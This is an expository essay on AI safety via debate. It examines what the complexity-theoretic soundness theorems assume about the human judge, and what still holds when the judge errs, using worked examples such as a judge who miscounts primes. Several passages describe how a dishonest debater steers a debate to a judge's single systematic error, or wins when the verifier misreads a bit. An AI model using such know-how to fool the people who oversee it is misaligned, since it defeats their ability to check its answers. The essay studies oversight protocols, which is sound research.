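# The human judge as an oracle in debate theory: what the soundness theorems assume and what survives with real judges

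## What does it mean for a judge to define a language?

AI safety via debate is a proposed method in scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check unaided. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human decides which of them argued better, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed the idea.

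Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, has tools that let a weak checker get reliable answers from strong, untrusted machines. Several groups have used these tools to prove that, under stated rules, the honest side of a debate wins. In these theorems, the human judge is a fixed function from questions to answers, and that function determines which verdict counts as correct.

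### The debate game

In the 2018 version, debate is a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to some limit, and then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument down to a statement the judge can assess, and if both agents play well, that line is evidence about the whole tree of arguments they left out. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter in any given setting.

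A later paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), splits the judge's job between a human and an efficient mechanical procedure called the verifier. Its example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage has to be right, and human judgement decides what "right" means, but having experts read a whole contract for each training example would be impractical. The verifier therefore reads the debate, queries the human on a few narrow questions, and uses the answers to declare a winner according to the rules.

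### Problems as sets

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no problems, and they represent each one by the set of inputs whose correct answer is "yes". They call such a set a **language**, because they think of inputs as strings of symbols. The language for "is this number prime?" contains 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. An algorithm *decides* a language if it correctly determines, for every string, whether the string is in the language.

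Three families of languages come up constantly in the debate literature:

- **P** contains the languages that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists use this as a rough stand-in for "feasible".
- **NP** contains the languages in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer, as anyone knows who has compared solving a sudoku with checking a finished one.
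- **PSPACE** contains the languages that an algorithm can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play is a problem of this kind.

P lies inside NP, and NP inside PSPACE. Irving and colleagues match the three to what a judge can do, after replacing the human with a polynomial-time function $H$ that outputs one bit. If $H$ answers questions directly, it covers P. If an agent supplies a proof $x$ and $H$ only checks it, the pair can handle NP. If Alice and Bob alternate moves before $H$ rules, Alice wins the question $q$ under perfect play exactly when

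$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

An input is in the language defined by $H$ exactly when Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a follow-up, and so on, until $H$ answers "yes". With polynomially many turns, languages defined this way include every problem in PSPACE, provided that $H$ can be chosen to suit the problem.

For a fixed $H$, the formula defines one set of questions, those on which Alice can force a win. With a different $H$, the same two agents may play equally well and settle a different set. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for its own model, which counts how few bits a verifier must read. The verifier's function "completely determines" the function that the debate decides. One gets the debate's function from the verifier's by replacing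 each move by the debater who wants a "yes" with an OR and each move by the opponent with an AND.

### The judge as an oracle

Nobody can write a human down as an algorithm, so the later theorems replace $H$ with an **oracle**, a function that anyone in the model can query, getting each answer in a single step, without seeing how it works. Formally, it is a function $O: \{0,1\}^l \to \{0,1\}$ that takes an $l$-bit question and returns 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it to represent human judgement together with other outside feedback, such as search results and sensor readings. Here $O$ denotes the answers the judge actually gives, and $O^*$ denotes the **intended answers**, the ones the judge *ought* to give, which may differ. The 2023 definitions have no symbol for the intended answers.

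The other ingredient is the **judging procedure** $M$, the full procedure that would settle a claim by asking the judge every necessary question. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, gives the example of a researcher who wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics. These instructions are a program in plain English, and some steps call the oracle because only human judgement can settle whether a flaw is "clear".

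Write $M^O(x)$ for the output of $M$ on the claim $x$ when $O$ answers its questions. The **accepted language** is the set of claims that come out as "yes":

$$L(M, O) = \{\, x : M^O(x) = 1 \,\}.$$

Both letters matter. The instructions alone do not pick out a set of claims until somebody is there to answer the questions in them. (If the judge's answers vary from one asking to the next, the definition needs a margin: $M$ must accept every claim in the language with probability above 2/3 and every other claim with probability below 1/3.)

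Running $M$ in full may require a human answer at nearly every step, which debate is meant to avoid. Debate takes its roles from interactive proofs. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an interactive proof as one in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that some statement holds. Debate has two provers, here called **debaters**. Debater $A$ argues that $M$ would accept the claim, and debater $B$ argues that it would not. The **verifier** $V$ reads what it needs of their exchange, asks the judge a few questions (in the simplest protocols at most one, about a single disputed step) and outputs a verdict. In theory, the debaters can question $O$ too. In training, a model instead predicts what a person would say, so only the verifier's questions take up a human's time.

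Two properties make a debate protocol trustworthy in this framework. Each comes with a probability, $c$ above one half and $s$ below it.

- **Completeness:** if $x$ is in $L(M, O)$ and $A$ debates honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least $c$, whatever $B$ does.
- **Soundness:** if $x$ is not in $L(M, O)$ and $B$ debates honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at most $s$, whatever $A$ does.

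When the judge and the procedure are both deterministic, $c$ is 1 and $s$ is 0, so the honest debater always wins. Otherwise, repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between $c$ and $s$. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing time, while in the doubly-efficient version the honest debater is limited to polynomial time.

An "honest" debater, in the technical sense used here, follows the protocol's prescribed strategy, which means reporting what $M$ does when $O$ answers its queries. If the judge would get a question wrong, the honest debater predicts that wrong answer and bases the rest of its argument on it.

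### What one changed answer does

Suppose the claim $x$ is "this study belongs in the caffeine meta-analysis", and $M$ queries the judge on three questions: whether the study is free of clear flaws, whether it is a randomised trial, and whether it measures exam performance after at least six weeks. One version of $M$ accepts the study only if all three answers are "yes", and another accepts it if at least two are. The table gives each version's verdict for every possible number of "yes" answers, and the effect on that verdict of changing one answer.

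| Judge's answers | All three must be "yes" | After one changed answer | Majority | After one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 2 yes, 1 no | reject | accept if the "no" changes, otherwise reject | accept | reject if a "yes" changes, otherwise accept |
| 1 yes, 2 no | reject | reject | reject | accept if a "no" changes, otherwise reject |
| 3 no | reject | reject | reject | reject |

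If a study deserves three "yes" answers but the judge wrongly sees a clear flaw in it, then under the all-three rule the study is in $L(M, O^*)$ but not in $L(M, O)$. The debater who wants it excluded will always win, however skilled the opponent. Completeness and soundness still hold, because the study is outside the accepted language. The debater who wants it excluded is therefore the honest one in the technical sense, despite arguing for the wrong conclusion. Under the majority rule, the study stays in $L(M, O)$ despite the same mistake.

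Majority voting is not always more robust than the all-three rule. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and any one of the three answers can change, which gives 24 cases. The change reverses the verdict in 6 of these cases under the all-three rule and in 12 under majority voting. One changed answer can reverse a majority verdict when the answers are split but not when they are unanimous, so robustness depends on how far the tally is from the threshold. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a claim that holds if most of 99 published papers support it. If 50 papers support the claim, one changed answer overturns the result, but if 66 do, it takes 17. Chen and colleagues call an output "not very meaningful" if a few changed human answers would flip it, given how often people err.

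A single answer can also affect whether more than one claim is accepted. Suppose $M$ has to ask, for every study that used a take-home exam, whether a take-home exam counts as a final exam. The judge answers this general question once, and that answer determines whether the whole group of studies is in the accepted language.

### Computing the judge's verdict and being right

Discussions of debate often conflate two claims. The first is that *the debate computes $M$ with $O$*, meaning that the verifier's verdict matches what $M$ would have returned if it had been run in full with this judge. The second is that *$M$ with $O$ is right*, meaning that the result of that full run is correct, or safe to act on.

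The theorems prove only that the debate computes $M$ with $O$, because completeness and soundness are defined solely in terms of $L(M, O)$. If $O$ answers "yes" to everything, for example, the all-three rule accepts every study ever published, the honest debater argues for each of them, and both properties still hold. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* likewise aims for supervision that creates the incentives that unlimited access to human judgement would have created. Whether such access would be good enough is a separate question.

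Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, explicitly assumes that running $M$ in full would give a safe answer. A full run is also assumed to take too many resources, and debate addresses that problem. Irving considers the safety assumption demanding, because $M$ would have to query the judge often enough to overcome noise in the answers and find alternative questions that avoid the judge's systematic errors. He thinks developers are more likely to have a procedure $N$ that would be safe with an error-free judge but is unsafe with the human judges available to them. An efficient debate protocol for $N$ would produce its unsafe answers with fewer resources.

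Other work makes the same distinction in different terms. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, lists "good human input" as an ingredient separate from debate. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* compares debate with HCH, an idealised arrangement in which a human answers questions with the help of many simulated copies of themselves. Its author doubts that HCH should be the gold standard and, separately, that debate approximates it.

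The technical papers are less careful with their wording. Li and colleagues define $x \in L$ to mean that the correct answer on $x$ is "yes", but they also have the human judge rule on whatever sub-claim remains at the end of the debate. These choices are consistent only if the judge's ruling is correct. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduces an oracle for human judgement and later calls it the "ground-truth oracle". Neither usage invalidates a proof, because every step still holds if "correct" is read as "what this judge's answers imply". But a reader who sees "correct" in an abstract will probably take it to mean more than that.

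A correct verdict may still be unsafe. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe that a debater usually has many ways to win. It can choose among them based on what else they convey to the verifier, and the verdict will still be correct.

For some questions, there seems to be no gap between $O$ and $O^*$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that human judgement defines correctness in their contract example. If a clause is good just when a competent lawyer would say so, then that lawyer's answers are the intended ones by definition. Choosing a vacation is arguably similar. But whether a trial randomised its participants doesn't depend on what the judge makes of the write-up. Even in the contract example, the answers are the intended ones by definition only if they come from the lawyer one has in mind when writing the definition, and the lawyer who actually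 answers the verifier's questions may be more tired.

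## Does the 2018 debate theorem hold for a judge we did not choose?

The main theorem of the 2018 paper lets the theorist design the judge. Irving and colleagues state that for any problem $L$ in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" for which optimal play solves $L$ in a debate with polynomially many steps. We cannot design a human judge this way. At most, we can pick a person and write instructions, which the person may not follow.

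### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is the top level of a hierarchy of debates ordered by the number of statements. Each statement adds a quantifier in front of the judge $H$, $\exists$ for Alice's statements and $\forall$ for Bob's.

| Statements before the judge rules | The answer is "yes" when | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q) = 1$ | P |
| One, by Alice | $\exists x\; H(q, x) = 1$ | NP |
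| Two, by Alice and then Bob | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$ | $\Sigma_2$P |
| A fixed number $n$ | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q, x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1}) = 1$ | $\Sigma_n$P |
| Polynomially many | the same, with $n$ growing with the length of $q$ | PSPACE |

The third row is the first in which a second debater responds. Suppose $q$ asks whether some travel plan fits a budget and would still work if any one train were cancelled. Alice proposes a plan $x$, Bob sees it and cancels a train $y$, and $H$ checks the timetable. The answer is "yes" exactly when some plan works whichever train Bob cancels. Irving and colleagues pair the first row with supervised learning, the second with reinforcement learning (where people only have to score an answer), and the later rows with games. Complexity theorists believe that the classes get larger down the table, but nobody has proved even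 that PSPACE is larger than P.

For the last row, the 2018 paper relies on a textbook theorem, and the idea behind that theorem is itself a kind of debate. Take a machine that decides $L$ using $p$ bits of memory, where $p$ is polynomial in the length of the question. A snapshot of the machine records its entire state at one moment. There are at most $2^p$ snapshots, and a machine that returned to an earlier one would loop forever, so it must finish within $2^p$ steps. Alice claims that the machine gets from its starting snapshot $a$ to an accepting snapshot $b$ in that time. Nobody can check so many steps, so she names the snapshot $m$ at the halfway point, and Bob disputes either the half from $a$ to $m$ or the half from $m$ to $b$. Alice then names the midpoint of the disputed half, and so on. If $R_k(a, b)$ means that the machine gets from $a$ to $b$ in $2^k$ steps, each round applies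 the rule

$$R_k(a,b) \iff \exists m\; \forall (c,d) \in \{(a,m),(m,b)\}:\; R_{k-1}(c,d).$$

After $p$ rounds, a single step is left, and $H$ checks it against the machine's rules. If Alice's original claim is true, she can name the real midpoint every time, and both halves will be true. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob can keep choosing a false half until $H$ checks a false step. Alice can therefore force a win exactly when $q$ is in $L$.

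Debate with a polynomial-time judge can only solve problems that a program with polynomial memory can solve, because such a program can work out who wins by going through the possible exchanges one at a time and reusing its memory. Li and colleagues trace the underlying idea of unlimited provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to 1981 work by Chandra and others. The proof also holds if the program and the judge can both query an oracle, which is how later work brought human judgement into the theory.

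### Which judge, and who chooses?

The $H$ in this proof knows the rules of a machine that decides $L$. A different problem needs a different machine, and usually a different $H$. Let $D(H)$ be the set of questions on which Alice can force a win before the judge $H$, with the rules of the debate held fixed. The theorem says

$$\forall L \in \text{PSPACE}\;\; \exists H:\;\; D(H) = L.$$

In the theorem's order of quantifiers, the problem comes first and the theorist then picks a judge to suit it. If the judge is fixed first, optimal play decides only $D(H)$, which may not be the problem we wanted to solve.

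Some problems in PSPACE are *complete*, which means that a polynomial-time procedure can translate any question from any other PSPACE problem into a question of this one. A judge who suits one complete problem can still serve for all the others, provided that somebody translates the questions. The judging isn't hard, since it only requires checking one step of a computation. Irving and colleagues add that the result survives if the judge can only take in a few consecutive statements at a time. They infer that above some threshold of judge performance, only the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and they leave open whether people are above it.

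But the translation must start from a formally defined problem, such as counting the primes below a million, and whether a study has a "clear" flaw is not formally defined.

The post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* instead keeps the human fixed and varies the *strategy* the human follows. A training method "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answers. This is closer to what a developer could do, since a developer can give a judge new instructions for each problem. But it requires assuming that the human can reliably solve every problem in P. A commenter on the post objects that he can solve small instances of some NP-complete problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with input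 size, while people run out of time and attention at particular sizes.

The judge's strategy also has to be one that a person would be willing to follow. In the PSPACE construction, the judge accepts Alice's claims about huge computations until Bob challenges them, and never looks at the parts that neither side disputes. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* calls this strange behaviour for a human, and describes a judge who instead weighs each claim on its merits. The essay says the argument supports only NP with that judge, even though the debaters may be just as capable. A judge who understands the instructions may also depart from them. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that a person who cares about consequences may reward a more valuable statement over an answer to the question.

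*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) starts from a specified judge and examines whether optimal play leads to the true answer. It treats the judge as part of the rules of the game, not as a third player. In its simplest model, the world is a list of features, each argument truthfully reveals one of them, and the judge updates correctly but stops after $N$ arguments from each side. Suppose the question is whether ten features are all true, the judge initially gives each one a probability of one half, and all ten are true. With five arguments per side, the honest debater can reveal five of the features, while the other debater reveals irrelevant ones. The judge then gives "all ten" a probability of $1/2^5$, or about 3%, so optimal debaters will answer 3% when the truth is 100%. With ten arguments per side, the honest debater can reveal all ten features and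 the judge gets it right. Kovařík and Carey prove that $N$ arguments per side are enough for any question that depends on at most $N$ features, but that with one more feature the error can be as large as possible.

The shortfall comes from the debate's length and a rule that lets debaters reveal only single features, not from any mistake in the judge's reasoning. If Alice could claim "all ten are true" and Bob had to point to a false one, revealing one feature would be enough to decide the debate. Kovařík and Carey expect such high-level claims to be critical to debate's success. The set that debate decides therefore depends on the rules as well as the judge, and someone who cannot change the judge may still be able to improve the rules.

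"AI safety via debate" (2018) doesn't claim that its theorem covers people. It says that "these complexity class arguments are analogies only", and that whether humans are good enough judges is an empirical question. It describes an imagined debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate ends with a short inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints", which the judge can check as a matter of logic without knowing what either term means. The paper anticipates that readers will feel uneasy about this, and asks whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. A polynomial-time $H$ can't be fooled this way, because the theorem assumes that it computes the right function every time.

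### Counting primes with a judge who is wrong about 91

An example in the 2018 paper shows how much depends on that assumption. Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to some number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, subtraction gives the count for the upper half, and Bob names the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this with that half until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. There are $2^n$ numbers of up to $n$ bits, but the debate needs only about $n$ rounds, and the judge does only some addition and subtraction and one primality test.

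There are 25 primes up to 100, 15 of them up to 50 and 10 above. Suppose the judge believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime but classifies all other numbers correctly. The table shows how the dispute narrows to 91 when Alice defends the true total of 25 and when she defends 26.

| Range in dispute | Count if Alice defends 25 | Count if Alice defends 26 | Other half, where both versions agree |
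|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 1–50: 15 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 | 51–75: 6 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 | 76–88: 2 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 | 95–100: 1 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 | 92–94: 0 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 | 89–90: 1 |

The Alice who defends 25 says that there are 15 primes in the lower half and 10 in the upper, and Bob disputes the 10. She divides the 10 into 6 and 4, and he disputes the 4. She divides the 4 into 2 and 2, and he disputes the second 2, which covers 89 to 100. After three more splits, they reach the single number 91, for which Alice has claimed a count of 0. The judge wrongly says that 91 is prime, so Bob wins even though every count Alice gave was true.

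Alice would still have lost if she had lied along the way. The judge's answers add up to 26, so however she splits her 25 between the two halves, her count for at least one half must differ from the judge's. Bob picks that half each time, until they reach a number that Alice and the judge classify differently.

The Alice who defends 26 wins. If Bob follows the false counts down the table, they reach 91 with Alice claiming a count of 1, and the judge agrees with her. If he leaves that path earlier, for example by disputing the 15, he reaches a number that Alice and the judge both classify correctly, and he loses there too. The argument that Alice wins by telling the truth still works, except that "primes" now means "numbers that this judge calls prime".

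The judge was right about 99 numbers out of 100, but under optimal play the debate always gets the total wrong, because Bob can steer it to 91, the one number the judge gets wrong. The same error leads to a wrong count of the primes up to $x$ for every $x$ from 91 to 100. This judge would still give the right answer to a looser question, such as "Are there at least 20 primes up to 100?", because the judge's count of 26 and the true count of 25 are both above 20. An exact count has the same weakness as the majority of 50 papers out of 99 that Li and colleagues describe, since a single wrong answer is enough to change it.

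If the judge also mistook 97 for a composite number, the two errors would cancel and the correct answer, "25", would win again. But Alice would have to defend it with false counts. For the range from 89 to 100, she would have to claim two primes up to 94 and none after, because the true count of one in each part would lose.

Under the rules as stated, Alice can't tell the judge that 7 × 13 is 91, because the debate ends when a single number is left. One could add a rule that anyone who denies that a number is prime has to name a factor, and have the judge check only the division. "25" would then win, provided that the judge trusts the division over their initial belief. This repair works because every composite number has a factor that is easy to check. Whether a debater who claims "this study has a clear flaw" can point to something as easy to check depends on the flaw.

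Another option is to change the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest majority votes of several judges and training people to judge better, among other remedies for weak judging. Majority votes of three judges would give the right total if each judge slipped on a different number, but would still give 26 if all three thought that 91 is prime.

### How little of the debate the verifier reads

In the 2018 theorem, $H$ sees the whole debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) ask how much of it the verifier needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the number of bits, from the input and transcript combined, that a verifier must read to get the right answer in every case when the honest debater plays well. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

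Their upper bound comes from a form of cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of $s$ logic gates computes the function, with each gate combining two bits into one. Alice, who argues for "no", writes down the output of every gate. Bob either points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points out that Alice's own final output says "yes". It takes $\log s$ bits to name one gate among $s$ (with logarithms to base 2). The verifier reads those bits, then the value that Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit. The total is

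$$\log s + 3.$$

For a circuit of $2^{20}$ gates, a little over a million, the verifier reads 23 bits. Doubling the circuit adds one bit.

The same trick works on the judge of an ordinary debate. After Alice and Bob debate, Alice writes out $H$'s computation on the transcript and Bob points to an error in it, so the verifier doesn't have to run $H$. A polynomial-time $H$ corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, so the verifier needs to read only $O(\log n)$ bits, or at most a constant times $\log n$, for an input of length $n$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that $O(\log n)$ bits are enough for exactly the functions in PSPACE/poly.

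The "/poly" means that the algorithm receives *advice*, an extra string of polynomial length that may depend on the input length $n$ but not on the particular input. The string need not be computable. In the proof, the advice describes the verifier as a look-up table that gives the next bit to read after each sequence of answers, and the verdict at the end. A verifier that reads so few bits can encounter only polynomially many sequences, so the table has polynomial length.

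This means that the theorist may choose a new verifier for every input length, and choosing the judge can amount to knowing the answer in advance. For an example that is not in the paper, we can number all computer programs and let the answer to every question of length $n$ be "yes" if program number $n$ eventually stops, and "no" otherwise. No algorithm can decide this for every $n$. But for each $n$, either the verifier that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no" is correct, and neither reads a single bit. The problem belongs to PSPACE/poly because a suitable verifier exists for each length, even though nobody has a general way to tell which one it is.

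The paper's conclusion says that for inputs of a million bits, verification takes only around 20 queries regardless of the problem's complexity. That figure is the minimum for a function that depends on all of its input bits. A verifier that reads at most $\ell$ bits can depend on at most $2^\ell$ different positions, so such a function with $n$ input bits needs at least $\log n$ queries, or about 20 when $n$ is a million. A randomized verifier that may err a third of the time still needs at least $\log n - 3$. The upper bound grows with the circuit for the original judge. For a million-bit input, it is 43 bits if the circuit has $n^2$ gates and 63 if it has $n^3$. Both are tiny compared with a million, but the bounds hold only if the verifier reads every bit correctly.

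Suppose Alice gives one false value in the circuit of $2^{20}$ gates and computes everything after it consistently. Bob points to the faulty gate. If the verifier misreads any of the 20 bits of Bob's pointer, it checks a different gate, finds nothing wrong and declares Alice the winner. If it reads the pointer correctly but misreads the output of the faulty gate, the values seem to fit and Alice wins again. A computer can read pointers reliably, so in practice the risk is in any bit a human has to supply. The 2026 model has no such bit, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values as an open problem, asking how such questions would affect the number of queries.

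The prime count shows how much would depend on such a bit. Alice could write down whether each number up to 100 is prime, together with a running total, and Bob could go straight to 91 without any halving. Eight bits are enough to point to one of those 200 entries, and the judge then answers one question. Counting the primes without a debate would take 100 answers from this judge, 99 of them right, and would also give 26. The debate reaches the same total from a single wrong answer. A test on numbers drawn at random would have shown that the judge is 99% accurate, but in a debate Bob chooses the number that matters.

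## Why is the human judge treated as a black box?

A single prover can also reach PSPACE. The class **IP** contains the problems for which one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier who tosses coins. The verifier must accept true claims with probability above 2/3 and, whatever the prover does, accept false ones with probability below 1/3. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE, so one prover covers the same problems as the 2018 debate theorem. A second debater requires more training and must be as capable as the first, but it is useful because Shamir's proof needs a written-out computation that the verifier can turn into algebra, and nobody has written out human judgment as a computation.

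### Theorems that survive an oracle

Complexity theorists test how much a proof depends on a computation's internal steps by giving every party the same oracle $O$. They write P$^O$ for the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide when it may query $O$, and likewise for other classes. A theorem **relativises** if it stays true for every choice of $O$. The theorem that P lies inside NP relativises, because an algorithm that can solve a problem alone can ignore any proof it receives, with or without an oracle. In 1975, Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ, so no argument that works for every oracle can settle whether P equals NP.

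A proof that only involves running a program, or recording snapshots of it, usually relativises. The midpoint argument behind the 2018 theorem is an example. It ends by checking one step, and if that step is a query to $O$, the checker makes the same query and compares the answers. A proof that involves rewriting the program's instructions in another form may not relativise, because the oracle has no instructions to rewrite.

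A relativising theorem about debate holds whatever function the judge computes, even one that wrongly labels 91 as prime. Its proof therefore can't rely on any regularity in how people judge.

### How one prover convinces a verifier

The proof of IP = PSPACE starts by turning a logical formula into arithmetic, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, "not $x$" becomes $1-x$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These expressions give the correct truth values when the variables are 0 or 1, but also have values at other numbers. The proof uses numbers from a *finite field*, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with every result reduced modulo 101.

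Suppose a dishonest prover claims that $\forall x\,\forall y\,(x \lor y)$ is true. The formula is false, because $x$ and $y$ could both be 0. The arithmetic version of "$x$ or $y$" is $\varphi(x,y) = x + y - xy$, and each "for all" becomes the product of the values at 0 and 1.

1. The verifier asks for $\varphi(x,0)\,\varphi(x,1)$ as a polynomial in $x$. The true answer is just $x$, but its values at 0 and 1 multiply to 0, which would concede the point. The prover sends the constant 1 instead.
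2. The verifier picks a random field element for $x$, say 37. The prover now has to defend the value 1 at $x = 37$, where the true value is 37.
3. The verifier asks for $\varphi(37,y)$ as a polynomial in $y$. The true answer is $37 - 36y$, whose values at 0 and 1 multiply to 37. The prover needs a product of 1, so it lies again and sends the constant 1.
4. The verifier picks a random value for $y$, say 5, and works out $\varphi(37,5)$ itself. It is $37 + 5 - 185 = -143$, or 59 modulo 101. The prover's polynomial gives 1, and the verifier rejects.

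The prover could escape detection only if its false polynomial agreed with the true one at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. The degrees here are at most 2 in the first round and 1 in the second, so the chance of escape is at most 3/101, or about 3%, and a larger field would make it smaller. Longer formulas need extra steps to keep the degrees down, since each quantifier can double them. With those steps, the verifier's work stays polynomial, even though the formula's variables have exponentially many combinations of values.

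### A question with no words

In step 4, the verifier evaluates the formula at $x = 37$ and $y = 5$. Suppose we add the judge to the formula, for instance by replacing "$x$ or $y$" with "$x$ or $O(x,y)$", where the two bits pick out one of four questions about a study. The judge can answer questions 00, 01, 10 and 11, but the verifier needs the answer to question (37, 5), and there is no such question. A judge pressed for an answer would have to make one up, and it would almost certainly not fit the other four answers as the algebra requires.

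One can still define the missing value. Exactly one polynomial, of degree at most 1 in each variable, agrees with the judge on all four real questions. Modulo 101, its value at (37, 5) is

$$43\,O(0,0) + 22\,O(0,1) + 54\,O(1,0) + 84\,O(1,1).$$

None of the four weights is zero, so the verifier needs all four answers. With 30-bit questions, it would generally need about a billion. A powerful prover could compute the sum and report the result, but the verifier would have no efficient way to check it. Chen and colleagues give a single-prover protocol that avoids this difficulty when the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial that anyone can evaluate over the field.

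### Why a different proof would not help

The failure of one proof leaves open whether another might succeed. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, closed off that possibility for nearly every oracle. Take a judge who settles each question by tossing a coin once and then sticks to the answer. With probability one, such a judge $A$ gives

$$\text{IP}^A \neq \text{PSPACE}^A.$$

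The proof uses whether the judge says "yes" to an odd number of the $n$-bit questions. A program with little memory can compute this by going through the questions one at a time and keeping one bit that records whether the number of "yes" answers so far is odd. A polynomial-time verifier can query only a tiny fraction of the questions. With $n = 30$ and a limit of $n^3 = 27{,}000$ queries, the chance that it queries a typical question is at most about 1 in 40,000.

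Changing the judge's answer to one question that the verifier rarely asks turns an odd tally even, so the correct verdict flips. But the prover can carry on as before, and the verifier can detect the change only if it asks that question. If the verifier accepted the true claim with probability above 2/3, and asks the altered question with probability below 1/3, it still accepts with probability above 1/3 after the claim has become false, which is too often for a valid interactive proof. The verifier therefore fails for at least one judge in almost every such pair. Chang and colleagues repeat the argument at increasing input lengths, and the fraction of judges for whom any given verifier is always right shrinks to zero.

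Tallies like this are as fragile as a computation can be, because changing any one answer always changes the result. But Chang and colleagues also prove a result about claims that a single counterexample could refute. Suppose the caffeine review covers 32,768 studies, each with 15 quality tests, and the claim is that no study passes all 15. If exactly one does, a prover who wants the claim accepted won't mention it, and a verifier who picks 100 studies at random and checks them fully has about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Their theorem also rules out cleverer strategies.

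This claim is easy to settle when Bob has an opponent. Bob names the study he thinks passes all 15 tests, Alice names a test she thinks it fails, and the judge answers one question, whether the study passes that test. If the study passes all 15, Alice loses whichever test she names.

Chang and colleagues also analyse what happens to the midpoint game when a coin replaces Bob. The prover still names the midpoints, but the verifier tosses a coin to decide which half to examine. For a computation of $2^{20}$ steps with a single faulty one, 20 tosses lead to the fault about once in a million attempts, whereas Bob finds it in one game because he can choose the faulty half each time. The coin's small chance is still enough for a single prover to cover PSPACE relative to *every* oracle, if the verifier need only accept true claims with probability above 1/2 and false ones with probability below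 1/2, by however small a margin. But detecting such small margins would take an exponential number of repetitions.

### What survives with two debaters

Deciding whether a formula $\exists x_0\,\forall y_0 \cdots \exists x_m\,\forall y_m\;\varphi(x,y)$ is true is PSPACE-complete, and its quantifiers match Alice's and Bob's alternating moves in the 2018 debate, with $\varphi$ in place of $H$. If $\varphi$ contains calls to $O$, the verifier passes them to the judge. The debaters supply only 0s and 1s, so the judge can answer every call, and nothing else in the proof changes. Debate with a polynomial-time verifier therefore equals PSPACE whatever the judge is like.

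Russell and Sundaram (1993) proved this result in *The Relativized Relationship between Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems, IP and PSPACE*, long before anyone applied it to AI. Their technical condition is that a PSPACE program must write its oracle queries in its own limited memory, which rules out exponentially long queries.

Without an oracle, a verifier that tosses a few coins can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of a suitably encoded debate. Russell and Sundaram also showed that with a random oracle this fails with probability one, even for NP and even if the verifier may read up to $n^k$ bits, for any fixed $k$. They use a problem whose oracle questions are more than $n^{2k}$ bits long, so the verifier can't read enough of the debate to find out which question to ask. The 23-bit verifier of the previous section avoids this limit only because it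 has no judge to consult. In the doubly-efficient protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the verifier's running time may grow in proportion to the length of a single question, so it has time to read the whole question.

The same pattern appears in **NEXP**, the much larger class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Nobody could send such a proof to a verifier, let alone have a person read it.

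| Class | Enough when every step is written out | Enough when steps may consult the judge |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate with each other | Two competing debaters, with cross-examination |

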